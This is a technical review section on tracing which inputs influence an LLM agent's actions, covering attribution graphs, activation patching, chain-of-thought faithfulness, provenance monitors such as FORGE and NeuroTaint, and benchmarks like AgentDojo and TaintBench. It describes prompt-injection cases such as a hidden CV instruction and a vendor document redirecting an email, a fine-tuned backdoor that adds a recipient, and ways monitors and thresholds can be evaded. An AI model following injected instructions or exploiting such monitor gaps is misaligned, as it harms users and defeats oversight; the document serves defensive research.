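An attribution graph resembles a provenance graph for a single token, but it is weaker evidence than a log. It is built from a replacement model that only approximates the original, so it can omit contributions that the replacement fails to reproduce. Each graph also covers only one prompt and one predicted token, whereas an email contains many tokens. People then have to work out what the features in the graph represent. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates this laborious step, but the descriptions then depend on a second model's interpretation.

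Research on agents has concentrated on how a model decides to use a tool. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) traces how the wording of the request, the task, the tool definitions and the call format contribute to starting a call, then changes the model's internal state to test the effect. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) uses recorded multi-step runs to train probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state. Before each action, the probes estimate whether the agent needs a tool and how risky the next call is. The study also switches off individual features to test which ones matter. Both approaches could help explain why an agent called send_email at all, but a provenance graph would also need to show which document led to the call.

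### Reading a role and changing an action

Activation patching directly tests whether part of a model's internal state affects its action. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy part of its state from one run into the other, and let the second run continue. If the action changes, it is sensitive to that part of the state. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) combines patching with probes to study indirect prompt injection.

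The first experiment tested whether a probe could use a model's internal state to distinguish commands given as instructions from commands given as data. For example, a sum was an instruction when it followed "Execute this request" and data when it followed "Summarize this note." The experiment combined 60 commands with six sets of wordings, both roles, and versions with and without quotation marks, for a total of 1,440 prompts. The probe read the state at the last token before the model's answer.

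The hardest test reversed the link between role and quotation marks after training, so a probe that relied on the marks would fail. The probes still reached an AUROC of 0.924 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama-3.1-8B, while a classifier using only surface features, such as length and punctuation, scored 0.508. The states therefore contained information about the command's role that its format could not explain.

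#### Depth

To test whether this information affects actions, Yu and colleagues computed a role direction, the average difference between the states for instructions and for data. They then took 100 pairs of requests, one needing a weather tool and the other a calculator, and copied the state at the last token from the first request into the second. In some runs they copied only the part along the role direction, and in others everything except that part. The table shows how often the choice of tool flipped in Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers.

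| Layer | Whole state copied | Only the part along the role direction | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 100% | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 100% | 98% | 7% |

Probes could already read the role at layers where the patch never changed which tool the model chose. A provenance system that read labels at those layers would find a clear signal, even though editing it there did not affect the choice.

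The large effects at later layers need careful interpretation because both requests in each pair were genuine instructions. They had the same role but needed different tools. If copying the part along the role direction changes the tool, that part must carry information about more than role. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures sensitivity along the direction and does not isolate a difference in role.

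#### Position and setting

For attacks on AgentDojo, they computed another direction from the difference between runs in which the agent obeyed the injection and runs in which it resisted. They then reduced the state's component along this direction at different positions in 96 new runs.

| Position of the edit | Successful attacks, Qwen | Successful attacks, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 84.4% | 83.3% |
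| Last token before the action | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Injected text | 28.1% | 30.2% |
| Random other token | 83.3% | 82.3% |

The effect also depended on the length of the run. When the team edited only one position in Qwen at layer 24, attacks succeeded in 25 percent of one-step runs but in 84 percent of runs with three or more steps. Editing the whole tool result lowered the overall success rate from 54 to 32 percent. This may be because the model can reread the injected text from positions the edit did not change.

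Editing the role direction reduced successful attacks from 46 to 26 percent in the controlled prompts. But in a separate set of 240 AgentDojo Slack runs, the same kind of edit only reduced the rate from 34.6 to 33.8 percent. Editing a direction learned from obeyed and resisted attacks in Slack reduced it to 21.2 percent. Directions learned from tool results had little effect on attacks through stored memory, and vice versa. On Llama, an attacker who adapted to the edit succeeded 27.4 percent of the time, compared with 26.3 percent without it.

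Reading a label from inside the model therefore does not prove that the labelled information influenced the action. Suppose a probe on the reader agent detects that the vendor's document contains a command. The probe could give the same reading whether the agent obeyed the command or recognised and ignored it. Even a successful edit shows only that the action is sensitive to that change. As Yu and colleagues note, it does not establish how the unedited model used the information. An engineer could store the probe's reading beside an event as a reason to investigate, but should not record it as an edge marked as proven influence.

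### The written chain of thought

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this chain of thought is much easier to read than their internal states. If the mail agent writes "the offer names this address as the contact", the sentence seems to show where the "to" argument came from.

The reasoning is an output, so it has may-depend edges from everything in the context window. Once written, it also becomes an input and can influence the action, which is why CausalArmor blanks it out after flagging a tool result. But when the model writes the address, it can attend directly to the vendor's document as well as to its own reasoning about the document, so the document can influence the address without that influence appearing in the reasoning.

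A chain of thought is called faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* looks for mismatches between the two by building attribution graphs for selected parts of the reasoning. This check does not depend on the model's own account, but it inherits the errors of the replacement model.

Related tests suggest that models are unreliable at identifying sources even when asked directly. Xu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether particular inputs had reached an output, including outputs it had written itself. It answered yes almost 99 percent of the time, so its answers were nearly useless for finding the unused inputs. Štorek and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the harder task of finding the influential tokens in other models' runs. Across three benchmarks, its AUROC was 0.73 with the five highest-ranked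 tokens and 0.87 with fifty, compared with 0.80 and 0.91 for GIF, so a stronger model can recover a good deal from the text alone. Neither test measured whether the reasoning a model writes while it works is faithful.

A provenance graph should record the chain of thought as an event, like any other message. The chain of thought can help in choosing which source to test first, but the graph should still include an edge for a source that the chain of thought never mentions.

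### Influence from training

All these methods look for influence from the context window, but the weights also affect every output. Yu and colleagues gave the same 480 prompts to six models. Injected commands succeeded 47.0 percent of the time with Qwen-2.5-7B and 27.1 percent with Llama-3.1-8B, although both models completed all the harmless tasks. Because the prompts were the same, the difference came from the models, and Yu and colleagues suggest training and chat format as possible reasons.

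A run-time graph cannot trace such a difference to particular training examples. Software could add a node for the weights, with an edge to every model output. Those edges would be correct, but the node would appear in every slice and could not distinguish one action from another. Re-run tests cannot trace the difference to training examples either, because they change the context and keep the weights fixed.

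This matters if someone has tampered with the training data. Suppose an attacker fine-tuned (further trained) the mail agent's model to add a certain recipient whenever an email mentions an invoice. If the user then asks for an email about an invoice and no untrusted document is present, the slice contains only the user's request, even though the recipient came from the attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accounts for such backdoors by treating the model as untrusted whatever its origin, so that the monitor's protection does not depend on the model behaving correctly.

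A monitor could stop this email if its policy requires every recipient to match an address from an approved source. A policy that only checks for untrusted ancestors would let it through. Requiring approved addresses would still miss a backdoor that makes the model choose the wrong one of two approved addresses. To help with later investigations, an operator can record the exact version of the weights used in each run and keep a separate history of the fine-tuning data. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, engineers can then find every run that used a model trained on it.

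### Models behind an API

Many companies use models through an API, which returns text but not attention weights or gradients. A smaller open model, called a surrogate, can process the same prompt and output as a substitute. CausalArmor obtained its probabilities this way.

Štorek and colleagues used Qwen 3 0.6B to analyse runs by Qwen 3 32B and by GPT OSS 120B, which is about 200 times its size. They passed the most influential passages to an LLM judge. The judge's attack-detection scores changed by less than one percentage point when the small model did the analysis instead of the model that produced the run, though the judge may have compensated for some differences between the two analyses. Xu and colleagues tested 12 pairings of a surrogate model with the target model it stood in for, without such a judge. Macro-F1 with the surrogate ranged from 4.2 points below to 3.2 points above macro-F1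 with the target itself.

The targets in both studies were open models, so the researchers could check the surrogates against them. Only the provider can make this check on a closed model. A provider may also hide the model's reasoning, and Xu and colleagues ran their models with reasoning turned off. If a closed model chooses a recipient during hidden reasoning, the surrogate has to analyse the final answer without the text that led to it.

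A surrogate model can find patterns that predict influence in another model, but its attention weights and gradients describe only its own computation. As with CausalArmor, an attacker who knew which surrogate was used could test attacks on it.

### Graded labels

If every source has some influence, labeling one "untrusted" doesn't show how much influence it has. Geometric Information Flow (GIF) is a proposed way to measure that amount in bits. It makes small random changes to the numbers that represent a passage, then measures how much an observer could learn about those changes from the next token.

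Computing this exactly would take too long, so GIF uses a simpler mathematical model of the LLM's behaviour near the actual prompt. With a single number as input and two possible outputs, the score is

½ × log₂(1 + τ × J² × p × (1 − p)).

Here τ is the size of the random changes, J is how strongly the input shifts the model's preference between the two outputs, and p is the probability of one of them. If τ = 1 and J = 2, the score is 0.5 bits when the model is undecided between the outputs (p = 0.5) and about 0.03 bits when it is 99 percent sure of one. The full formula covers many inputs and outputs at once.

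Štorek and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens job applicants. A CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeys. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the injected text, 27 to the trusted hiring rules and 16 to the rest. GIF can also score the influence on part of an action. In one AgentDojo run, the agent sent an email to the attacker's address but with the wrong content, so the benchmark counted the attack as a failure. GIF attributed 31 percent of the influence on the address to the injected text.

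A policy might then block an action when the untrusted share exceeds a threshold, instead of whenever any untrusted text is present. The proofs behind GIF do not yet support such a rule, because they guarantee only that the score does not underestimate the flow as the changes shrink toward zero. Replacing Dana's address with the attacker's is a large change, and the earlier price example shows that a confident model can depend on a large change while barely responding to small ones. Štorek and colleagues also found that raw scores were not comparable between methods. In their main design, GIF only selects the most influential passages. An LLM judge then decides whether to allow the action, and no proof covers that decision.

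Sightline offers a statistical guarantee instead. Its developers collect inputs that outputs are known to have used, taking one from each of n groups of programs. To miss at most a fraction α of such inputs, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold at position

k = α × (n + 1), rounded down.

With 199 groups and α = 0.01, k is 2, so the threshold is the second-lowest score. Sightline drops the label of any new input that scores below it. If the new case comes from the same kind of source as the 199 groups, the chance of dropping a label that should have stayed is at most 2 in 200.

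At this 1 percent level, Sightline removed between 44 and 66 percent of the unnecessary labels in the tests on program calls. On AgentDojo, with α set to 5 percent, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, and an integrity policy still blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack. With only 34 calls, a true failure rate of up to about 8 percent is consistent with this result. More importantly, an attacker does not draw prompts from the same source as the calibration data, and may search for the rare cases that score below the threshold.

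A dependable guarantee would have to hold for any text the attacker could write, including large changes and inputs that make the model confident. It would also have to cover whole runs, because small amounts of revealed information add up. If each of 200 output tokens can reveal at most 0.1 bits beyond the earlier ones, the whole message can reveal up to 20 bits, which is enough to identify a six-digit number.

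The acceptable amount also depends on the action. A tenth of a bit about the price list may not matter in an email to Dana, but a single bit from an untrusted document can determine whether the company pays an invoice. For now, an operator could keep ordinary labels for blocking and use graded scores to choose which sources to show the user when the monitor asks for confirmation. A wrong score could still mislead the user, but it could not remove a label on its own.

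## Measuring what tracking costs and how accurate it is

Tracking influence adds four kinds of overhead: storing the graph, checking each action, making extra model calls, and blocking legitimate work. A system can have little of one kind and a lot of another. For example, FORGE usually checks an action in less than a millisecond, but its refusals can add seconds to a run.

### Storing the graph

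Suppose a run has 200 events and each depends on all the earlier ones, as can happen with a single agent that keeps its whole history. The second event has one incoming edge, the third has two, and the last has 199. The total is

1 + 2 + … + 199 = (200 × 199) / 2 = 19,900.

A recorder could instead store only the 199 edges that link each event to the next. Every event would still be reachable from all earlier events, so every backward slice would stay the same.

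FORGE draws fewer edges, because each tool result has only one incoming edge. If a 200-event run starts with a user request and then alternates between model outputs and tool results, its rules produce 10,099 edges, all but 99 of which lead into model outputs. The number still grows with the square of the run's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of edges.

Keeping only immediate links saves little when events do not form a chain. Suppose 100 files arrive in parallel, and 100 agents with separate context windows each read all of them and write one message. The graph needs all 10,000 edges from files to messages, because no other path connects a given file to a given message.

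Leaving out redundant edges can also remove information that a policy needs. In the six-event example, two of the eight edges (e2 to e5 and e1 to e6) are unnecessary for reachability. Without the edge from e1 to e6, the email's slice would be the same, but the graph would no longer show that the mail agent had read the user's request directly. That direct link is part of the case for trusting Dana's address.

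Approvals create a more dangerous problem if the policy stops searching backwards when it reaches an approved event. Suppose the user approves the reader's summary, but the mail agent had also read the vendor's document directly. The recorder might have dropped the edge between them because a path through the summary already existed. The search would then stop at the summary and miss the document. Storing only immediate links is therefore safe only if every policy depends on reachability alone.

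The text of the events can take more space than the edges. If each of the 200 events contains 500 tokens, storing each event once takes 100,000 tokens, while logging the full prompt at each of the 100 model calls takes 5 million. FORGE gives each message an identifier, so it can represent a history as a list of identifiers. However, it keeps a copy of the graph in memory for every worker process that evaluates policies.

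Stored text is also a security risk. In their survey, Wang and colleagues note that traces may contain credentials, confidential documents and private memories, and they recommend collecting less data, restricting access and limiting how long operators keep it. But deleting text can remove what an auditor needs to check. They raise the option of protecting only the graph's structure against tampering, which could reveal that events were deleted or reordered without revealing their contents.

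### Dependence explosion in operating systems

Researchers who trace attacks on ordinary computers faced a similar problem, called dependence explosion, before LLM agents existed. A web browser may run all day, reading thousands of pages and writing many files. A recorder that doesn't track what happens inside the browser has to treat each file as dependent on everything the browser read before writing it. An investigator who traces one malicious download backwards may therefore find a whole day's browsing in its recorded history.

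Storing fewer edges does not solve this, because the last event in the 200-event run has 199 ancestors whether the graph contains 19,900 edges or 199. Remedies have to remove false dependencies or help investigators search through them.

One remedy is to divide a long-running program into smaller units. In 2013, Kyu Hyung Lee, Xiangyu Zhang and Dongyan Xu described BEEP, a system that treats each pass through a program's main loop as a separate unit. If a browser handles one page in each pass, BEEP records a downloaded file as depending on that page and not on the whole day's browsing. BEEP also links two units when one reads memory that the other wrote.

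Another remedy is to postpone slow, detailed taint tracking. RAIN, which Yang Ji and colleagues described in 2017, records a computer's activity in enough detail to replay it later, then applies this tracking only to the processes that matter to an investigation. Other systems shrink the log by dropping repeated events, such as multiple reads of an unchanged file, when this doesn't change search results.

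An agent's closest equivalent to BEEP's units is a new context window for each task. This works only if no summary or saved memory carries over, and software cannot divide a single model call this way. NeuroTaint is closer to RAIN because it runs its slower test only when comparing texts finds nothing.

### Fast checks and slow refusals

Palumbo and colleagues timed FORGE on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. With 32 agents handling airline requests at once, the median check took 0.19 milliseconds at the server, including any wait for the graph to update. Measured at the agent, the median was 0.72 milliseconds, which also includes instrumentation and communication with the server.

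In a separate test that repeatedly replayed 998 recorded requests against a finished graph, the server made about 24,000 decisions per second. A live system would probably make fewer because it would also have to add new events to the graph. Longer runs could also slow the checks, and Palumbo and colleagues suggest updating earlier results instead of re-evaluating the policy from scratch each time.

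FORGE added much more time to each run on AgentDojo than 100 checks would take. At 0.72 milliseconds each, 100 checks would add less than a tenth of a second. The table compares three set-ups with GPT-4o, each covering 5,230 runs. In all three, the agent's software repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Set-up | Mean run time | Runs with a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 5.93 s | none |
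| FORGE, checking the origin of individual arguments | 7.70 s | 1,726 |
| FORGE, using FIDES's policy on the whole context | 10.18 s | 3,032 |

With the argument-level policy, the median run time rose by about 6 percent and the mean by 30 percent. Retries probably explain most of the difference. FORGE refused nothing in two-thirds of these runs, so the median mostly reflects runs without refusals. In the other third, the agent received an explanation of the refusal and could try something else, which takes at least one more model call. If all the extra time came from runs with refusals, those runs took about 5.4 seconds longer on average.

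Palumbo and colleagues do not break down the AgentDojo delay, but they attribute a similar delay in another test to retries. In that test, a group of agents assessed drug side effects and needed approval before searching a US government database. FORGE blocked 40 searches across 15 trials, and each time the agent had to obtain approval and search again. Trials took a mean of 67.3 seconds with FORGE and 59.4 seconds without it, a difference of about 3 seconds per blocked search. Mean cost rose from 5.9 to 7.1 cents per trial.

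A policy can also make the check itself slow. In one demonstration, a FORGE rule prevented a personal assistant from saying why its user was unavailable (for a medical appointment, for example). The rule had a language model read each reply before the assistant sent it. This takes a full model call, so the sub-millisecond figures do not apply.

### Auditing after the run

NeuroTaint works on finished logs, so it doesn't delay the agent. Cai and colleagues report that its audit adds an average of 0.25 seconds per execution unit. That is roughly 350 times the median time the agent measured for a FORGE check, but NeuroTaint has to compare texts rather than just look up recorded edges, and the extra time matters little in an overnight audit.

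NeuroTaint's queries about hidden influence average 457 tokens each. If a run has 10 sink calls and each has 8 possible sources, NeuroTaint may need 80 queries, or about 37,000 tokens. Defences that re-run the agent before an action make their model calls while the user waits, and AgentSentry roughly doubled the number of calls.

### Counting lost work

The number of refusals is a poor measure of lost work, because an agent may find another way to finish and some refusals prevent mistakes. On τ²-Bench, agents still succeeded in 52 of the 68 airline trials in which FORGE refused an action. Across all airline trials, FORGE raised the success rate from 74.7 to 81.5 percent. The policy encoded the airline's rules, so a refusal could stop an agent from cancelling a booking against those rules.

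A better measure is the share of harmless tasks that agents complete with and without the monitor. On AgentDojo, FORGE's argument-level policy reduced this share from 83.7 to 62.5 percent. But these figures do not show why the tasks failed. The graph may have contained a false edge, label creep may have restricted the context, or the policy may have been too strict about a history that the graph recorded correctly.

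### TaintBench

To measure whether a system identifies influence correctly, researchers need cases where they know the answer. Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a set of 400 such scenarios across 20 frameworks (software kits for building agents). In half of the scenarios, content from a source is meant to reach a sink or change what the agent does there. The other half also contain a source and a sink, but the source is not meant to influence the sink. Two of the researchers reviewed every scenario.

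The team ran NeuroTaint and a version of FIDES on agents using GPT-4.1-mini. They ran each scenario five times and used the majority result.

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Flows detected, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Precision: share of alarms that were correct | 0.921 | 0.505 |
| Recall: share of flows detected | 0.935 | 0.540 |
| F1 | 0.928 | 0.522 |

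F1 combines the two rates:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A program that raised an alarm in every scenario would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. FIDES scored lower than this, partly because Costa and colleagues designed it to enforce labels while an agent runs, not to detect flows afterwards. In this comparison, it treated a path from a source to a sink as strong evidence of a flow, so it often raised an alarm when the two merely appeared in the same run.

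FIDES also raised no alarms in four of the 20 frameworks, which account for 40 of its 92 missed flows. This may reflect how the researchers connected it to those frameworks. Without those four frameworks, its F1 would be about 0.58, still far below NeuroTaint's overall score.

NeuroTaint's developers wrote the benchmark, and its groups of positive scenarios match their system's detection stages. On two benchmarks from other teams, NeuroTaint had almost no advantage over FIDES. Their F1 scores were 0.994 and 0.993 on the basic version of InjecAgent, and both scored 0.760 on part of ToolEmu. Those benchmarks label unsafe actions instead of flows, so they don't show which system traces influence better. An independent benchmark with flow labels would be a stronger test.

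#### What the labels and false alarms hide

TaintBench labels each scenario by its design, regardless of what happens in a particular run. When Cai and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent instead of GPT-4.1-mini, NeuroTaint's recall fell from 0.935 to 0.547. They suggest that the stronger model often refused the attack before it reached a sink. Those runs had no flow to detect but still counted as misses. Recall therefore depends on both how often the agent lets the influence reach a sink and how often NeuroTaint detects it.

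NeuroTaint's false alarms were also concentrated in scenarios where the text at the sink was about the same subject as the source but did not come from it. It raised a false alarm in all 14 of these scenarios, but in only 2 of the other 186 harmless ones. The average false-alarm rate of 8 percent therefore depends heavily on the mix of scenarios. A company whose documents all describe similar products, as the vendor's offer and the internal price list do, could see a much higher rate.

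The benchmark may also understate false alarms. NeuroTaint normally reports a match when the similarity between two texts reaches 0.60, but Cai and colleagues used a threshold of 0.95 for what they call "safe-control policies". This may mean that they applied the stricter threshold to harmless scenarios, which an operator could not do because nobody knows in advance which runs are harmless.

### When harmful flows are rare

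Half of TaintBench's scenarios contain a flow, but harmful flows may be much rarer in ordinary use. Let r be the recall, f the false-positive rate and π the share of checked flows that are harmful. The share of alarms that are real is

r × π / (r × π + f × (1 − π)).

Suppose one flow in 1,000 is harmful, the recall is 0.935 as on TaintBench, and the false-positive rate is 5 percent. This rate is an assumption, and it is lower than the one NeuroTaint had on the benchmark. Out of 100,000 flows:

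- 100 are harmful, and the system detects about 94 of them.
- 99,900 are harmless, and the system raises an alarm for 4,995 of them.

About 94 of roughly 5,090 alarms are real, or just under 2 percent. At NeuroTaint's measured false-positive rate of 8 percent, the share would be about 1.2 percent. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall below one in 1,000.

The calculation may still be too favourable, because NeuroTaint detects influence rather than harm. In the benign run, the vendor's document does influence the email, so an alarm would be correct by TaintBench's criteria but useless to a security team. An agent that summarises web pages all day would trigger many such alarms unless a policy filtered them out.

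Cai and colleagues tried a second stage, in which a language model reviewed the 203 scenarios that NeuroTaint had flagged and decided whether each action was unsafe. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the reviewer, this stage removed all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 correct ones. However, the reviewer's instructions mentioned the kinds of harmless case in the benchmark, which may have made the task easier. Even if they didn't help, zero false alarms in 200 harmless scenarios would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 1.5 percent. At that rate, if one flow in 1,000 were harmful, only about 6 percent of alarms would be real.

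### Why attack success rates do not measure edges

Many of the systems described so far report how often attacks succeed on AgentDojo. This rate is useful for judging a defence as a whole, but it is weak evidence that the graph is correct. A monitor that blocked every tool call would stop every attack that needs one, whatever its graph contained. Extra edges can also lower the attack success rate by making the monitor block more calls.

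Missing edges may not affect the rate either. If the graph lacks the edge from the vendor's document but includes another untrusted source, the monitor may still block the email. The agent may also ignore the attack. In the FORGE tests that repeated the user's request and used no monitor, GPT-4o resisted about 86 percent of the attacks. In the runs where it resisted, a graph with missing edges could have the same result as a complete one.

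An attack can also succeed when the edges are correct. In three FORGE runs, an injected instruction made the agent book the most expensive hotel on the dates the user had requested. The policy allowed the booking because it did not check the user's limits on price and rating. In other runs, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer. FORGE did not monitor that answer because it involved no tool call.

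AgentDojo can also count an attack as successful when the attacker's tool calls were blocked. With the user's request repeated, it counted 43 successful attacks out of 4,745 against FORGE's argument-level policy, but in 33 of them FORGE had blocked every attacker tool call that the agent attempted. Excluding these 33 lowers the success rate from 0.9 to 0.2 percent, even though the graph is the same.

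### Testing with known influences

Among the 25 entries in their benchmark catalogue, Wang and colleagues found none that follows influence through a complete run and labels all its relations, from evidence and tool results through memory and intermediate claims to actions and recovery. Some benchmarks label the evidence behind an answer, and others label flows from source to sink. The researchers built the catalogue by following citations from 15 starting works and had no independent second coder, so they may have missed a suitable benchmark.

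They argue that adding more tasks of the current kind would not close this gap. Researchers also need runs with labelled edges and a way to replay them. Until such a benchmark exists, a team can build a smaller test around its own agents:

1. **Plant influences with known paths.** Replace the models with simple scripts that copy a made-up product code from the vendor's document to the summary and then to the email. The correct path is then certain. Include decoys, such as a document on the same subject that the scripts load but never use. Then repeat the test with real models, and use re-runs to check whether the planted text actually had an effect.
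2. **Remove instrumentation.** Switch off one recording point at a time, such as the one that logs the price list. Count the paths that disappear, and check whether the monitor notices the gap or treats the missing history as trusted.
3. **Paraphrase the content.** Have the agents copy it, reword it, translate it and reduce it to a yes-or-no answer. In some runs, let it affect only the choice of tool.
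4. **Lengthen the chain.** Pass the same content through 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, including other agents, shared memory and later sessions.
5. **Let attackers adapt.** Tell them how the system draws edges and give them many attempts. They should try both to hide a real source and to create false edges that blame an innocent one.

Results on TaintBench give an adaptive attacker some reason to vary wording and length. NeuroTaint detected all 60 flows that involved direct copying or closely matching text, but only 35 of 42 where the content was reworded over several steps. The attacker should also try methods Cai and colleagues excluded, such as instructions in images and letters replaced by similar-looking characters.

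#### Scoring the graph

Each edge should be scored according to what it is supposed to mean. A may-depend edge records only possible influence, so including a document that was in the context window but went unused is not an error. The main measure for these edges is how many planted paths the graph misses, while slice size shows how much extra material the cautious approach includes. Edges meant to record actual influence should also be scored for false positives. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting separate results for edges taken directly from a log and edges inferred by a system, since only the logged edges can be checked against the log.

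Real runs are harder to score because there may be no single correct graph. Two careful annotators could disagree about whether a document that was present but unnecessary counts as a dependency. Wang and colleagues suggest three solutions: accepting any graph from an agreed set, scoring each edge by how many annotators included it, or keeping only the edges needed to explain the output. The last option would discard duplicates, so if two documents contained the same hidden instruction, the graph might include only one. A team using any of these methods should also report how often its annotators agreed.

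Replay can supply some of the answers, but testing every possible edge in a 200-event run could take 19,900 replays, one per edge. Checking a random sample is more practical. Other errors are detectable without an outside answer, such as an edge showing that an agent used a record after the system had marked it invalid.

The test also needs enough harmless runs to measure rare false alarms. To show with 95 percent confidence that the false-positive rate is below one in 1,000, a team would need about 3,000 independent harmless runs with no false alarms. TaintBench has 200 harmless scenarios.
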